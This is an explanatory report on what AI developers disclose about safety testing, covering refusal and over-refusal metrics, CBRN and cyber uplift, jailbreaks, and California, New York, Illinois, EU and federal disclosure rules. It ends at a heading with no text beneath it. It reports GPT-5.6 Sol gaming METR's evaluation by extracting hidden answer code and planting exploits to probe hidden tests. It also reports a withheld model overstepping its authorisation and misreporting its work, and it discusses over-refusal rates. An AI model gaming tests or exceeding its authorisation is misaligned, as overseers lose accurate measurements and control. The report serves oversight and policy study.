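# Disclosure of AI safety testing: what developers should report about refusals, CBRN and cyber uplift, and known jailbreaks

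## What is a safety-testing disclosure?

A safety-testing disclosure is a developer's account of the tests it ran to find out whether an AI model could help cause serious harm and whether the model's safeguards would work. Most of it appears in a model report, usually called a "system card" or "model card", which companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) publish with a new model. Developers share other results privately with governments or outside testers, and keep some to themselves. Until recently, developers alone decided what to share and with whom, but laws in California and the European Union now govern some of those decisions.

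These documents are long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on the most severe risks begins on page 71, after chapters on harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, health advice, factual errors and the model's conduct when it works unsupervised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, condenses the card into seven points for general readers. Five of the seven compare Astra with earlier models ("significantly more robust", "better aligned"), and only one of them contains any figures. Most people who read anything about a model's safety will read a summary like this, so the evidence behind it is important.

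### What developers test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper lists nine policies that cover when and how often to test, typically during training, before deployment and again afterwards. The dangers that come up most often in the companies' policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Many policies treat biological weapons as part of a wider category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

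A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. For example, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

A test's result depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. For instance, a tester who gives a model one attempt at a hard problem may record a failure when the model would have succeeded within twenty attempts. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain a commitment on elicitation.

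A score also needs a *baseline*, the human or machine performance it is compared with. OpenAI's policy, for example, measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools that a novice could use in 2021. A baseline makes it possible to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

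A *safeguard evaluation* tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from misusing a model's abilities. A *refusal*, the simplest of these protections, is when the model declines a request, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Developers often report a refusal rate, the share of a stated set of requests that the model declines, and some also report over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might present a forbidden question as role-play and rephrase it until the model answers. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works on most requests in a forbidden area.

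The two kinds of evaluation can give figures that look contradictory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests what the model can do. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which measure how often the model refuses someone trying to get around its defences. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Terminology adds to the confusion, because Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" for a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and excludes tests of specific capabilities.

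### Measurement, risk assessment and decision

Model reports often mix measurements, risk assessments and decisions, which should be kept separate. A measurement is a score on a test. A risk assessment is a judgement, based on scores and other evidence, of how likely and how severe a harm is. A decision is the company's choice, made after that assessment, to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

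Astra's path to release contains all three. The measurements include a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that test material may have been in the training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

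OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. One of the two alternative definitions of that level is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in *many* hardened, critical, real-world systems without human help. No test score is equivalent to meeting that definition. Somebody had to assess whether results from a browser and an operating system were enough evidence about many systems, and a reasonable person could have reached a different conclusion. OpenAI then decided how to respond. It delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened its safeguards and released it with the most advanced cyber functions open at first only to a small group of testers.

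The decision also depends on a second assessment, that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains these thresholds, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The assessment is therefore not a promise about an attack on a single hospital.

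A higher risk level does not settle the release decision either. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that this was the first model it had deployed externally at the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

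The weakest part of a disclosure is usually the step from measurement to assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. On the biology results for Claude Mythos 5.2, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the next threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have crossed it. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on regulation, proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions they use to get from test results to claims of safety. Without those assumptions, readers can check a report's arithmetic but not whether the results support its safety claims.

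### One model, three scores

Even the measurement may be less reliable than it looks. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people rather than how long the model runs. METR estimates it from how often the model completes each of more than 100 coding tasks, which take skilled people from a few minutes to a day.

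GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it planted exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) therefore calculated the result three ways:

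| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the test's reliable range |

None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did, although finding a hole in a test environment is also a skill, and a worrying one. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The choice also affects comparisons between models. At 11.3 hours the model was roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats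 so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A company that wanted to look either harmless or impressive could have published only one of these figures without saying anything false.

METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. It based its risk assessment instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Two weeks later, OpenAI went further in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), stating that the model did not reach even High, the lower threshold. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours" and "below Critical" would naturally but wrongly assume that the first had led to the second.

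Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report, alongside a test score, the purpose of the test, the scoring method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. In its example of uncertainty, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, roughly the range to expect if the test were repeated with different questions of the same kind. A rival that scores 87 may be no better. This kind of sampling error is easy to report because evaluators can calculate it with a formula. No formula would have revealed the cheating that METR reported. METR had to find it, define it and disclose what it did about it.

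### How model reports developed

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a machine-learning model, describing the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. System cards, which came later, also cover the product around the model, including its filters and usage rules, and report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. OpenAI published system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023.

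In 2023, several leading developers promised the White House that they would report their systems' capabilities, limitations and areas of appropriate use. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to give the federal government the results of red-team tests. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained primarily on genetic sequences. The order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

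Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many of these policies set capability thresholds, which gave developers a standard, fixed in advance, for judging the results in their model reports. Earlier reports had lacked such a standard.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early account of who should receive which information. It proposed that developers share details of training and deployment only with governments, but share evidence about risks, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. A developer would receive information only if it contributed some. The paper also warned that a legal duty to disclose test results might lead some companies to test less rigorously. Its scheme does not include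 the general public, a striking contrast with the system cards of 2026, which are read mostly by members of the public.

### Who needs to know what

Users, including businesses that build on a model, need to know how the version they can buy behaves. OpenAI warns, for example, that safety checks on Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. A capability score from a version with fewer restrictions is of little use to these users unless the report labels it as such.

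Researchers want to repeat a test, or at least compare its result with others, so they need the method in detail, including the prompts, settings, number of attempts and scoring rules. They cannot have all of it, because a public set of questions and answers about weapons would itself be a hazard, and any published test may end up in the next model's training data. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests that evaluators who withhold questions describe how they built and validated them, perhaps with synthetic examples.

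Governments need evidence of dangerous capabilities early enough to act on it, along with an account of safeguards and any incidents. Kolt and colleagues argued that an agency receiving this material must be able to keep it secure, understand it, act on it and stay independent of the companies. They expected that governments would have to build much of that capacity.

Outside evaluators need the most information because they check the developer's account. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to a version without guardrails, to the model's raw reasoning and to information about internal incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially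 sensitive. The plan is for evaluators to see this information and share their evidence and conclusions.

The public then has to rely on the evaluator and the terms of its work. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

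## What do laws already require developers to disclose?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for them. The state laws require large developers to summarise their own risk assessments, but let them decide which tests to run and how much detail to give. None of the three laws mentions refusals or jailbreaks. The European code calls for far more detail about tests, but most of it goes to a regulator rather than the public.

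California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, often word for word. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

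### Who the state laws cover

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving most of the computing to those stages. President Biden's rescinded order used the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure.

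A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must disclose anything about risk. A well-funded company with a very powerful model but revenue below that threshold would have to publish the model's release date and supported languages, but nothing about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

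### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The disclosures about risk concern only "catastrophic risk", which the three laws define almost identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

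- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The state laws cover weapons risks in which a model helps a person, but for cyberattacks they cover a model acting alone. If a criminal gang used a model to write an attack on a hospital network and directed it at every step, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much the model had helped. The laws therefore largely omit cyber uplift, which developers spend much of their testing effort on.

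The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion works as a rough baseline, but the laws don't require developers to measure a model against it or report the comparison.

Fifty deaths or serious injuries is far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the laws let each developer define the capability thresholds at which it thinks a catastrophic risk might arise, as long as it publishes how it defines them.

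### What developers must publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", turning the voluntary safety policies of 2023 and 2024 into a legal requirement. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and assesses the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

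The second document is a transparency report, due before or at the same time as the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give some basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework;
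- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps they took to follow the framework.

A developer can put all this in its system card. The laws don't define "summary" or "results", and they don't require scores, baselines, elicitation methods or the model version tested. A developer could write that it had assessed how much the model helps with biological weapons, found that it stayed below the company's threshold and used no outside evaluators. That would arguably cover the first three items for that risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards go far beyond this, so the laws would do little to stop either company from reporting less.

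The strongest protection for readers is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. But the ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption is broad enough that a developer that published only the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol could probably argue that it had acted reasonably.

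California's legislature seems to have wanted more than the law requires. The law's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some companies' reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. The operative sections make reporting mandatory but provide no standard. They encourage, but do not require, developers to match the industry's best practices.

New York and Illinois have each gone a little further. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE amendments, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask for test methods without passing another law. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".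 That will help researchers compare many reports, but it won't make a claim like "low risk" easier to verify.

### What goes only to government

The duty to publish begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it holds back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, even if its own staff use the model every day.

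The laws address this gap by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which developers can choose themselves in California but need the agency's agreement for in New York and Illinois. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office or the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, and are exempt from public-records laws. Because the state receives only summaries, it does not automatically learn much more about these tests than the public learns about tests of released models.

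Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California gives them 15 days after they discover an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a report to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Few test results would count as reportable incidents. An incident means harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around oversight in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer that discovered a universal jailbreak would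 have to report it as an incident only if it had led to one of these outcomes.

### Redactions, audits and penalties

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. None of the state laws requires them to send the full version to the government or sets up a procedure for challenging a redaction.

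The redaction rules may matter less than they appear to, because they apply only to what a developer has written for publication. A company that doesn't want to reveal how it tested a model for help with nerve agents can write a shorter summary instead of redacting the details, and then it doesn't have to explain what is missing.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, which predates final passage, a large developer must hire an auditor each year (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer must have no financial interest in the auditor, and the payment must not depend on the audit's outcome. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and reports any material departures from the law's requirements.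 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy that the state has a right to see is also redacted.

These audits check whether a company has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. A developer that promised one weak test and ran it properly could pass.

The three laws differ mainly in their timing and enforcement:

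| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

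Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that some duties in Illinois, including the audit, start a year after the rest. The engrossed bill also delays the framework requirement but not the transparency report. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require summaries of assessments made under frameworks that it does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

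Only the state attorney general can sue for these fines. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines apply only to large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million. For the largest developers it is trivial, and the risk of a public lawsuit probably deters them more.

### The European model report

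The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no revenue threshold. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

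The Act's definition of systemic risk covers significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale, including through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The code requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first two include the risk that a model will significantly lower the barriers for malicious people. This is close to the idea of uplift, and it covers human hackers, whom the state laws leave out.

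Signatories must send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release a model in the EU. They can have up to 15 more business days if they provide an interim report on time. The Model Report must describe the evaluations, including the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with human baselines. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Such samples might have alerted a reader to the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, although five samples could easily have included none of it.

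The report must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This requirement partly addresses thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's unexplained biology threshold, but the explanation goes to the AI Office rather than the public. Developers have to publish a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

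The code generally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. It does not require a compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act.

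### Which tests the laws name

Set against the kinds of test that developers run, the state laws are mostly silent:

| | Refusals | CBRN uplift | Cyber uplift | Jailbreaks | Test methods | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Silent | Only through the definition of catastrophic risk | Silent; covers attacks by an unsupervised model | Silent | Silent | Public summary of risk assessments and results |
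| New York RAISE Act | Silent | Same as California | Same as California | Silent | Silent, but the state could add rules | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Silent | Same as California | Same as California | Silent | Silent | Same summary in machine-readable form |
| EU Code of Practice | Given as one example of a safeguard | Named as a risk to assess | Named as a risk to assess | Named as an attack that safeguards must withstand | Required in detail | Full report to the regulator; summary for the public where necessary |

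The law can affect disclosure on subjects it doesn't mention. A large developer must describe in its framework how it reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outsiders to check that those measures work. If the framework promises jailbreak tests, the developer has to run them or risk a fine. But the developer decides whether to promise them, and a vaguer framework is easier to comply with. These provisions don't cover refusal rates for requests unrelated to catastrophic harm, such as requests for advice on self-harm.

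### The federal proposals

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main national commitment is an accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House in September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). None of these requires developers to publish test results, and nobody can enforce the accord in court because it is voluntary.

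The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it provides the legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that the pair had released on 4 June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also covered subjects such as a federal programme of voluntary model testing and the disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI.

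The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but changes the definition of a large developer to one with only $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. This would include well-funded companies with few customers, which the state laws largely miss. A third tier of "very large" developers starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

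The bill would require a transparency report much like the state ones, covering each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results in a machine-readable format. It doesn't mention refusals or jailbreaks. It would close the gap on cyberattacks, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also set the format of the reports, which could eventually produce the standard that California's legislature called for.

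The bill would let developers redact more from their public reports than the state laws do, including information about their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which would presumably cover the filters that jailbreaks are meant to defeat. But developers would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This seems better than the state laws, since someone outside the company could check whether a redaction was justified. A developer could still avoid that check by leaving details out of the report in the first place, unless the Under Secretary's rules prevented it.

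Large developers would need an annual outside audit of whether they had followed their framework, as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation", which would report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. They would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Safety tests alone can't establish this, so the verifiers would have to make their own risk assessment. They would have to describe their methods, and the developer would publish a redacted version of their report. Violations of the disclosure rules would cost up to $1 million each, with every day counting as a separate violation.

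### Would federal law replace the state laws?

Pre-emption, a federal law overriding state laws, has been the hardest political question. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill on frontier models had died in the state senate after the White House objected.

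The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower in subject, but its sponsors' summary includes no such time limit. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targeted. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their rules on companies that use AI, state purchases of AI and protecting minors.

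On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a redraft that reverses much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the new version would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and a lot depends on how it defines "more protective". California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than the 72 hours in the July bill. But a state law might cover more companies while requiring less of each, and then somebody would have to decide which law protects people more.

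Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues for one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses. His concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker here, because the three state laws share their main definitions and thresholds, a single system card can satisfy all of them, and small businesses don't train models of this size. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Even Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so the two sides are closer on this subject than on AI regulation overall.

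The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argues that federal rules already override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no power to do this. Neither measure repeals the disclosure duties in California, New York or Illinois. Developers could also challenge those duties under the First Amendment.

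The November elections have made the outcome harder to predict. Democrats will control both chambers from January (High Plains Public Radio, *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews*, 2026). This improves the prospects of a federal floor, though a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Proposals in the Senate include a bill from Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim and a framework from Maria Cantwell. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The New York and Illinois laws will be in force by then.

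## What should a report say about refusals?

No state law mentions refusals, so developers decide how to measure and report them. A refusal rate means little unless the report also gives the over-refusal rate and describes the test that produced both.

### How a refusal test works

Testers put together two sets of requests. The first contains things the model should decline. The second contains harmless requests that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a routine question about stopping a computer program. The testers send both sets to the model, and a grader, usually another AI model, classifies each response. This gives two rates:

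- refusal rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests
- over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

Without the second set, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Some researchers combine the two rates into one. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that accept audio, uses the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it doesn't, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. But a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and no harmless ones scores 0.947, and so does a model that refuses every harmful request and 10% of harmless ones. The second model is clearly better for questions about nerve agents, but a pharmacist asking about drug doses would probably prefer the first. A report should therefore give both rates, even if it also gives a combined score.

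How often a model refuses harmless requests is a poor guide to how often it complies with harmful ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two rates, though with so few models the true correlation could still be as strong as about 0.4 in either direction. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests. A developer who adjusts one rate may still affect the other. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

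### What the report must state about the test

A report should state where the requests came from and how many there were, whether the test used single messages or whole conversations, which languages it covered, the grader's error rate, and whether external filters were on. Each of these can change the result by more than the difference between two competing models.

The source of the requests determines how hard the test is. OpenAI builds its main set from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so it expects more failures than in ordinary use. Easier sets stop being informative once models pass nearly every test. Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of Anthropic's harmful requests, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that the real test had become how often the model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic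 added harder sets of both harmful and harmless requests in February 2026.

Changes like this make it risky to compare reports from different dates. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released 13 months later, gives a rate of 94.67%. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, and the difference doesn't show that failures quadrupled. The useful comparisons are within a single card, where the developer reports older models' results on the current test.

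Conversations are much harder for a model to handle well than single messages. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that suggested a risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of longer conversations on the subject. Another Claude model played the user in these conversations, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's experts had specified. Part of the gap exists because one bad reply fails the whole conversation. If a model had an independent 99.3% chance of getting each reply right, it would get ten replies in a row right 93% of the time. The rest of the gap is presumably because the test is harder and it is difficult to hold a position under pressure.

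Averages across languages can also hide failures. Anthropic combines results from seven languages into one figure. If a model failed 7% of the time in Hindi and never in the other six, and each language had the same number of requests, the report would show a failure rate of 1%.

The grader's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of harmful requests, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly marks 1% of good responses as failures. The report will show a failure rate of about 1.5%, and two-thirds of those failures will be good responses that were graded wrongly. Developers can estimate this error by having people check a sample of the grades. They should also check the requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as the grader, with instructions stating that every request is harmless, so the grading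 isn't set up to catch a harmful request that the researchers included by mistake.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran the main refusal tests in their cards without the external filters that they use in their products. The results show how the model itself behaves, but customers use the model and filters together. Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless requests, but Anthropic warns in the same card that its cyber filters will continue to block some harmless uses. A programmer who saw only the 0% would expect fewer interruptions than they would get. Developers should report both rates with the filters off and on.

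### What the rates mean in practice

Even an accurate test can mislead people about real use, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, and 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The model refuses 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the requests it refuses are harmful.

Refusing 100% of harmful requests would stop one more of them and leave the harmful share of refusals at about 2%. Cutting over-refusal to 0.05% would reduce total refusals to about 600, of which one in six would be for harmful requests. If a company used refusals to decide which accounts to investigate or ban, nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent when the harmful share was 2%.

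Readers can't use a published over-refusal rate directly in this calculation, because testers choose harmless requests that look harmful, whereas most real requests are about things like spreadsheets and holiday plans. A 0.5% rate in the test might therefore mean a far lower rate in ordinary use. To let readers do the calculation, a developer would have to publish the share of real requests its product refuses and an estimate of how many requests are harmful.

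A perfect score also needs an error margin. If a model fails none of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a model with a failure rate of *p* passes every trial with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. Its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1%. Haiku 5.5 also refused one of 300 legitimate requests (0.33%).

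Repeating requests provides less evidence than using new ones. In a coding test, Anthropic gave 61 harmful requests to Haiku 5.5 ten times each. The 610 results cover only 61 ways of asking for something harmful.

### Why a refusal rate can fall while safety improves

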